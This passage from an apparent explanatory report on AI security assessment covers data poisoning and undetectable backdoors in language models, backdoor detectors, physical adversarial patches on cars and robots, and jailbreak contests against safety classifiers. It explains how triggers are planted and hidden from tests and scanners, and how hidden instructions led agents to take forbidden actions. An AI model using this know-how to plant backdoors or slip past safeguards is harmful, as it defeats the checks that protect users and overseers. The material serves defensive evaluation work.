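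Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, however, and the team didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Reese and colleagues describe other work in which 0.1% of the training text was poisoned and backdoors for three of four goals lasted through later training. The exception was jailbreaking, probably the most useful of the four to an attacker. So 250 documents may not be enough to plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial assistant, but a low percentage of suspect data is no reason to think a model is safe.

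### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data to poisoned data can even make the poisoning work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these exchanges, none of which contained a German word, and the copy never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 exchanges plus 100,000 similar but clean ones that the original model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

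The effect also appeared where no model had generated the poisoned answers, and in a small image classifier:

| Behaviour learned | Trigger | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | An instruction to focus on passing the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
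| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, and the model finds it easier to link German to the task. It therefore answers Michael's other questions in English. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, so the model links German to the name instead. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

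$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 0.76.

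The language experiments used small models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves, and the increase in misaligned answers was modest. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none. Even so, a developer who tests each supplier's data separately could approve a batch that creates a backdoor when combined with the rest.

### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test that only queries the model. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This assumption is unproven, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

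One-way functions make digital signatures possible. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. A dishonest trainer can take any classifier *h* and add a signature checker to it. The new classifier treats part of each input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *s*:

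$$\tilde h(m,s)=\begin{cases}\text{the trainer's chosen answer} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. Whoever trained the classifier could sell applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The changed digits carry a valid signature, which makes the classifier approve the loan.

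The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Forging one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts at a common security level, or roughly 10²² years at a billion queries a second. Seeing other applicants' altered forms wouldn't help the bank produce a new one.

An assessor who can only query the model would therefore get the same results from the clean and backdoored versions, whether they measured accuracy, hired a red team or ran an adversarial search. Those results can support a claim about accuracy on ordinary inputs, but not a claim that the model has no backdoor, unless there is some other reason to trust whoever trained it.

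An assessor who can read the model's weights might notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights and all the training data. The trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. For one of the two networks, the proof relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

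The paper's conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible goes further than its theorems, which show only that a trainer can build undetectable backdoors. Other backdoors may be easy to find. The stronger result also doesn't cover deep networks, because training changes their initial random weights. An attacker who can only add documents to a training set has no obvious way to install a signature checker.

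### Defences in controlled tests

Filtering removes suspicious examples before training, but it would have had little to detect in the German experiment, where every poisoned answer was a plain list of numbers. Reese and colleagues also cite poisoned image sets in which no single example looked suspicious. Data provenance, a record of where each example came from, doesn't depend on how the example looks. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin, but their programme concentrated on finished models, and they don't report how much such records help.

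That programme, TrojAI, began work in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. NIST and its partners trained clean and poisoned models and tested competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.0.

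The teams mostly relied on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the team could learn from models already known to be clean or poisoned. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models.

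In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0. Every trigger in the poisoned models worked more than 95% of the time. In a follow-up on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. These scores are rough because the follow-up used so few models, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. But an attacker who can use a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that the detectors would catch such an attacker.

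Detectors also flagged some clean models, because clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. Removing a backdoor was harder than detecting one. TrojAI scored removal as the fractional drop in the attack's success multiplied by the fraction of general ability the model kept. Complete removal without damage would score 1, and the best entry for language models scored 0.52.

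*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner developed at Microsoft. Users need the model's files, but they don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. Poisoned models often respond by reproducing training examples, including poisoned ones.
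2. It repeats this with 510 settings for generating text and collects fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment before ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may pay little attention from the prompt to the fragment, become unusually certain of its next words, or depart from its normal answer.
4. It flags the model if one of the best candidates greatly changes its answers.

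The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in 18. The team itself had poisoned all but two of the backdoored models. Two earlier detectors did worse on these models than in their original papers, much as image defences often did when outsiders tested them.

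The scanner mainly targets fixed strings, and triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers when they already knew the hidden behaviour, and succeeded on toy models but not in more realistic settings. A method can also find the right subject without finding a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was a deployment marker. The paper's method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor.

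Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched a model's weights for backdoor triggers without running the model. The method ranked part of the trigger first among all vocabulary tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In eight further models, trained with a penalty, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although traces remained in the weights. An attacker who knows how the inspection works may therefore be able to defeat it.

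### What an assessor needs beyond queries

An assessor needs the model's weights and the means to run it on their own machines, because weight analysis and Microsoft's scanner both depend on the model's files. If the supplier fine-tuned an existing model, the assessor should also get a trusted copy of the original. Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when they could examine what fine-tuning had changed.

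The assessor also needs the training data in the mixture the developer used, with a record of its sources. Even with the data, the assessor can't rule out that a dishonest trainer changed the weights directly or tampered with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers from the customer or another trusted source. Such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and it's much harder to arrange when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise in designing the procedure.

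If the assessor can't get this access, the operator can limit some backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input, as randomized smoothing does, neutralises any backdoor whose trigger is small compared with the noise. The operator has to know how large a change the trigger makes, but a trainer who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

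## Physical trials on signs, vehicles and robots

In a physical attack, the attacker has to change an object instead of an image file, and has limited control over the pictures the camera takes. A stop sign fills a few pixels when a car is far away and a large part of the frame when it is near. The viewing angle distorts its shape, and daylight, shadows and the camera's settings alter its colours. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. The camera also takes many pictures as the car approaches, so a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next.

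### Optimising over random transformations

In 2017 Athalye and others proposed expectation over transformation, which many physical attacks now use. The attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many random versions of the scene:

$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(p,T)\big],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(p,T)\big]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(p,T_k)$$

Here *p* is the pattern, and *T* is a random change in viewing conditions, such as a shift, a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn from a range 𝒯 that the attacker chooses. The loss *L* is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants. At each step the attacker draws *K* random changes, averages the loss over them and adjusts the pattern to lower the average. Athalye and others used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

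The attacker has little reason to expect success outside the chosen range. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) shifted the image by up to five pixels, varied its brightness by up to 10% and changed its contrast slightly. That range covers small differences between one vehicle approach and the next, but not night or heavy rain.

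The stickered stop sign came from a similar search. Eykholt and colleagues optimised the change over pictures of stop signs at different distances and angles, and confined it to sticker-shaped areas. Their classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, but a car first needs a detector to find the sign in the whole frame. In 2018 they adapted the attack to detectors.

### Patches, people and faces

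An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers a limited area, but the attacker can change that area as much as they like. Brown and others showed in 2017 that printed patches could fool image classifiers. A patch doesn't have to touch the object it affects. Fernandez and colleagues put one on the advertising panel of a simulated bus shelter, close to a crossing where a pedestrian was stepping into the road. They tested three driving models that describe the scene in words and recommend an action. Dolphins, one of the three, mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the attack and in 21.2% with it. For LeapVAD, the share fell from 94.6% to 48.2%.

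Other researchers have fooled vision models by giving people something to carry or wear. In 2016, Sharif and others printed patterned spectacle frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition model or pass as a particular other person. In 2019, Thys and others showed that a printed board held in front of the body could hide a person from a widely used detector. Both groups had full knowledge of the models they attacked.

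Face recognition at a locked door is probably easier to fool than a surveillance camera. The attacker stands close to the camera in steady light, may be able to try several pairs of glasses, and needs only one match. Someone hiding from a surveillance camera has to stay undetected the whole time they are in view, including while walking and turning.

### Four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. The team presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them. The cars have five functions to attack between them: C1 recognises only stop signs, C2 recognises stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 recognise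 only speed limits.

The team couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks, which they computed on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They reproduced three published methods for making a sign undetectable. Three methods, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations. For each one, the team drove the car past the altered sign three times on the roof of an empty car park, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. All the cars displayed unaltered signs every time.

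| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt and others) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. The two that worked did so in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from C2. The published transfer rates predicted the results poorly. The attack with the highest rate failed in every run, and the one with the lowest rate produced one of the two successes.

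The 6.67% is an average over cars that differ greatly, so it doesn't describe the risk to any one of them. Two of the six altered stop signs worked against C2 every time, and an attacker could rent the same model and try signs until one worked. Each combination was also run only three times, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, three failures out of three are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%.

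Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because it includes every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands. The team also measured only what the car displayed, and a driver watching the road can still see a stop sign with a sticker on it.

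### How a memory of signs changes the odds

Part of the gap may come from the way the cars store signs. The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. C3 and C4, for example, displayed the speed limit as they passed where the sign had stood. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, whereas these systems kept it until the car had passed the sign's position.

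An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while a false sign is almost certain to appear at least once (1 − 0.1²⁰).

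Treating the pictures as independent is a simplification, because pictures taken a moment apart look much the same. If the attack either worked at all 20 moments or failed at all of them, both chances would be 90%. The true chance of hiding the sign is probably between 12% and 90%.

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to convert results for single frames into an estimate for a whole approach:

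$$\text{Hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{Appearing}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The car's approach to the sign is divided into *n* stretches of road. In stretch *i*, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the share of frames in which the real sign stays hidden, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the share in which a false sign appears. The sign is detectable over a distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v*, and the system needs time *t* to store a sign. The car therefore has *d*/(*vt*) chances to store it.

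Hiding attacks look much weaker under the formula, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success over a whole approach is 6.6%. It hid the sign in all frames between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres, and one weak stretch is enough to make the attack fail. SIB falls from 87.1% of frames to an estimated 45.1% over a whole approach. SIB's false-sign attack worked in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but its estimated success over a whole approach is 87.6%. The team didn't try false signs on the four cars, so this prediction still needs testing on a commercial system.

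The car's speed also affects whether a hiding attack succeeds. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph and less than four seconds at 30 mph. If storing a sign takes one second and the attack works 90% of the time at each chance, the formula gives a 9% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The slow runs in the car park may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

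The memory can't be the whole explanation. C1 resisted all six altered stop signs although it showed no sign of having a memory, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did have one. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably matter at least as much.

### Driving systems in a simulator

A self-driving car has other components between its image model and its wheels. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which an attack made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without changing how the full driving system behaved.

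In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition (TCP, NEAT and Rails) without altering their code. They ran the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, where each steering or braking command changed what the camera captured next, a setup known as closed-loop testing. They assumed an attacker who knows the image model but not the rest of the program, and who can place one patch in the scene.

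Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs. Against TCP, the team also tested a patch of random noise and one optimised without correcting for lighting, colour and camera resolution. Neither stopped the car, so the result depended on both the pattern and the corrections. The attack was easier in simulation than it would be on a street, because the team switched off lighting effects on the patch after finding that simulated daylight bleached its colours.

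Patches designed to steer the car off course misled the image models in TCP and NEAT but didn't take the car out of its lane. TCP's model predicts a path, and a separate rule compares that path with the next point on the car's GPS route. If the two differ too much, the program steers towards the GPS point instead. When the team disabled the rule, the same patch pushed the car out of its lane. When they disabled NEAT's rules, the car still stayed in its lane, probably because the controller that turns a predicted path into steering commands smoothed out the error.

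The results probably differ because the program could check its direction against the GPS route but had no comparable way to check that the road ahead was clear. The steering result holds only for an attacker who doesn't know about the rules. An attacker who knew them could aim for a steering error just small enough to pass, or choose a better location. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's GPS rules make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, which could leave many places where an attack might work.

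Fernandez and colleagues also used CARLA. They report that their patches made the three driving models recommend the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the attack, the models recommended inappropriate actions in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. These percentages measure recommendations, not collisions, and a rule like TCP's might have overridden many of the recommendations.

### Robot arms

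Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and directly outputs the robot's next movement. Wang, Han and colleagues attacked one such model, OpenVLA-7B, on a real robot arm (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, published June 2026).

The attacker sees only the start of a task, 40 frames by default, before committing to one fixed patch, and also needs some information from inside the model. The method finds the part of the picture to which the model gives the most weight when processing the instruction, and places the patch there. It then optimises the pattern to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply away from its earlier movement.

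For the physical trial, the team printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it in the workspace, facing the overhead camera. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% (36 of 50) | 12% (6 of 50) |
| Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% (29 of 50) | 8% (4 of 50) |

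Chance can't explain differences this large. But the team doesn't report a trial with an ordinary picture of the same size, so some of the drop may come from having an unfamiliar object in view. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much. In its simulations, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. It failed 86.0% with a patch optimised using only the model's output movements, and 100% with one optimised using full access. The harmless patch therefore added 16 points to the failure rate, far less than the drops of 60 and 50 points on the real arm.

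Han and colleagues also tried a natural-looking printed patch on a real arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. They don't report how many trials they ran, so the test shows that the attack can work on hardware but not how reliably. Designing a patch without access to the model's internals took about 200,000 queries by default, which is feasible for someone who has a copy of the model but much harder for someone in a factory.

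Compressing or blurring the robot's pictures gave almost no protection in simulation. The attack from the June trial made an average of 81.0% of tasks fail with no defence, 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring.

### Sensor fusion and consistency over time

Sensor fusion combines a camera with other instruments, such as radar or LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses). A printed patch that hides a pedestrian from the camera leaves the LiDAR reading unchanged. Fusion is less useful for road signs, because the distance to a sign doesn't reveal what is printed on it. A stored map of signs could help, but for 12 of 13 car brands, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the cars combine the camera with any other source to read signs.

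The protection also depends on how the system handles conflicting sensor readings. If a car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a real obstacle, but only one sensor to make the car brake for a false obstacle. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, fooling one sensor is enough to hide a real obstacle. A developer who requires both sensors to agree in order to prevent needless braking therefore makes real obstacles easier to hide.

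Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on autonomous vehicles and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against sensor fusion. They also describe two attacks that defeated fusion. Cao and others shaped an object that both the camera and the LiDAR missed, and Hallyburton and others used a LiDAR attack that overrode the camera's evidence. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false LiDAR signals to create false obstacles. These attacks take more equipment or preparation than a sticker, so fusion still makes attacks harder.

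A system can also check whether its detections are consistent over time, and flag a pedestrian who vanishes for two frames or jumps three metres sideways. This works best against attacks that succeed intermittently. Fernandez and colleagues report runs averaging 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive failures, with frames half a second apart, and conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree wouldn't stop their patches. Their run lengths are rough, because at the stated speeds and viewing distances each approach would last only about seven frames. But an error that persists for most of the approach would still pass this check.

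Some methods that smooth detections over time can prolong an error. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Jia and others in which a few frames of slightly misplaced detections sent an object tracker onto a false path, which it kept following. The sign memory in the commercial cars has a similar weakness, because it corrects a brief failure to detect a real sign but also preserves a brief detection of a false one.

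### When component failure predicts system failure

Zhang and colleagues traced how an error in one part of a vehicle could affect its movements. For example, a false obstacle generally has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking, and attackers find it difficult to create false LiDAR objects within five metres of modern sensors. But a false vehicle further away that seems to be moving into the car's path could make the software predict a collision and brake early. A component error that seems harmless can therefore matter once another component extrapolates from it. This analysis relies on expert judgement about typical designs, so it is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating how often an attack would succeed.

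A component's failure predicts the system's failure well when the component's output goes almost directly to the controls, as in the robot arm. It predicts much less well when one good frame is enough for the system to recover, as with a hidden sign, or when an independent source can overrule the component, as with TCP's steering. Even then, the component result is a reason to investigate further. C2 would have seemed fairly safe based on RP2's published transfer rate of 18.9%, but one version of the attack hid the stop sign every time.

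An assessor can use component tests to find promising attacks cheaply, but must then test them on the complete system, with its own sensors, at the speeds and distances of its intended use. The assessor also has to define failure by its consequences. A robot arm that freezes while holding bread only fails its task, but the same fault could injure a person working beside the arm. Failing to detect a stop sign does little harm if the car only displays signs to an attentive driver, but could cause a crash if the car relies on detection to brake.

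## Contests, bounties and professional red teams

Red teaming is an organised attempt by people, often helped by software, to make a system fail. People can invent strategies that no attack program contains, and in Nasr and colleagues' contest they broke every scenario in which they competed against a search program. But their results are hard to repeat because they depend on who takes part, how long they try and what the organisers pay for. Talent is also hard to spot in advance. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best attacker on the original version of the company's contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

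### The 2025 contest on AI agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest that invited the public to attack AI agents. The contest's sponsors included several large developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight companies.

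The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of success. In one, a shopping agent has information showing that its user is 14, and the participant tries to make it buy a gun. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, which participants could appeal to experts.

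More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour that the contest targeted. The paper's average success rates are higher, probably because they count user sessions, which can contain several attempts:

| What the agent did | Hidden instructions | Direct attacks | Both kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a forbidden action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
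| Leaked confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Produced forbidden content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Adopted a forbidden objective | – | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Any of these | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

These rates also reflect how the contest worked. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had practised for weeks, so its rate may be too high. Some prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, which gave participants a reason to reuse methods that worked.

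The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker only had to change the forbidden task, worked for 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A company that uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes should therefore not assume that the two will fail independently.

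### Harder targets, fewer attackers

Models have become harder to break since Gray Swan held its first contest in 2024. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that skilled participants at that time could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

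*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Protection was uneven, though, with safeguards against biological misuse taking 5 hours to break and those against other harmful content taking 10 minutes. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

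Gray Swan relaunched its platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026 with a contest on hidden instructions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios came out each week until 2 November. The rules required a person to direct each agent under test. Fredrikson says attacks on agents take much more technical skill to set up than fooling a chatbot did, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If he is right, a public contest may turn up nothing because too few capable attackers took part.

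### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published results from several human tests of one defence, so readers can follow it through successive versions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that block dangerous scientific information. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. It might permit explanations of household chemicals and forbid instructions for purifying restricted ones.

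1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. A language model also generates new attacks.
3. The developers train two classifiers on the results, along with a large pool of harmless text.
4. One classifier checks the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate is too high.

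In the first bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 183 of them were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole subject. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants knew how the system was built, and most could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

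Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports obtained answers to all ten questions, though nine obtained answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000. Many of the best results exploited the scoring, for instance by eliciting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. One report also revealed a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

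The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Compared with the unprotected model, a later version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the bounty participants had not attacked this version.

### The public demonstration

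Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test, held from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. Had the test ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had got past all eight questions.

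Anthropic points out that participants learned immediately from its automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the test, though in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. However, a determined attacker may have more than a week.

Willison (2025) objected to the success rule in the first bounty, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned about people without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps. If such a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This is a reasonable defence of the rule for novices, but a much weaker one for an expert who is missing one step,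 because a partial success could supply it.

### The second version

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in terms that looked harmless when read without the question. These tricks also made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

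Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. To reduce the cost, they added a cheap first check that decides which conversations the larger classifier needs to see. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their raw scores for harmfulness:

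$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues record a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack gets the guarded model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
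| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The classifiers clearly need much less extra computation than before. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final version's overhead at about 1%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table.

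The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have exposed 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. The protected models also differed between tests, which did not all use the same questions or prizes.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty on the two-stage version had found one either, but experts outside that bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

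Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, also relied on classifiers. HEAL Security reports that a pre-launch bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Within days of the release, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the published examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

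A jailbreak technique also prompted the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), but that figure covers only a known attack. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). By then, the pre-launch results no longer applied to the safeguards in use.

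### What professional teams do before a release

Professional testers often get access that outside attackers lack. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave government testers its classifiers' scores and kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. Such access saves time, so a failed attack by these testers is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than one by outsiders who spent equally long.

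OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from a non-profit organisation that publishes software-security guidance, divides the work into eight phases:

1. planning
2. reconnaissance
3. mapping the attack surface, meaning the routes by which an attacker could reach the system
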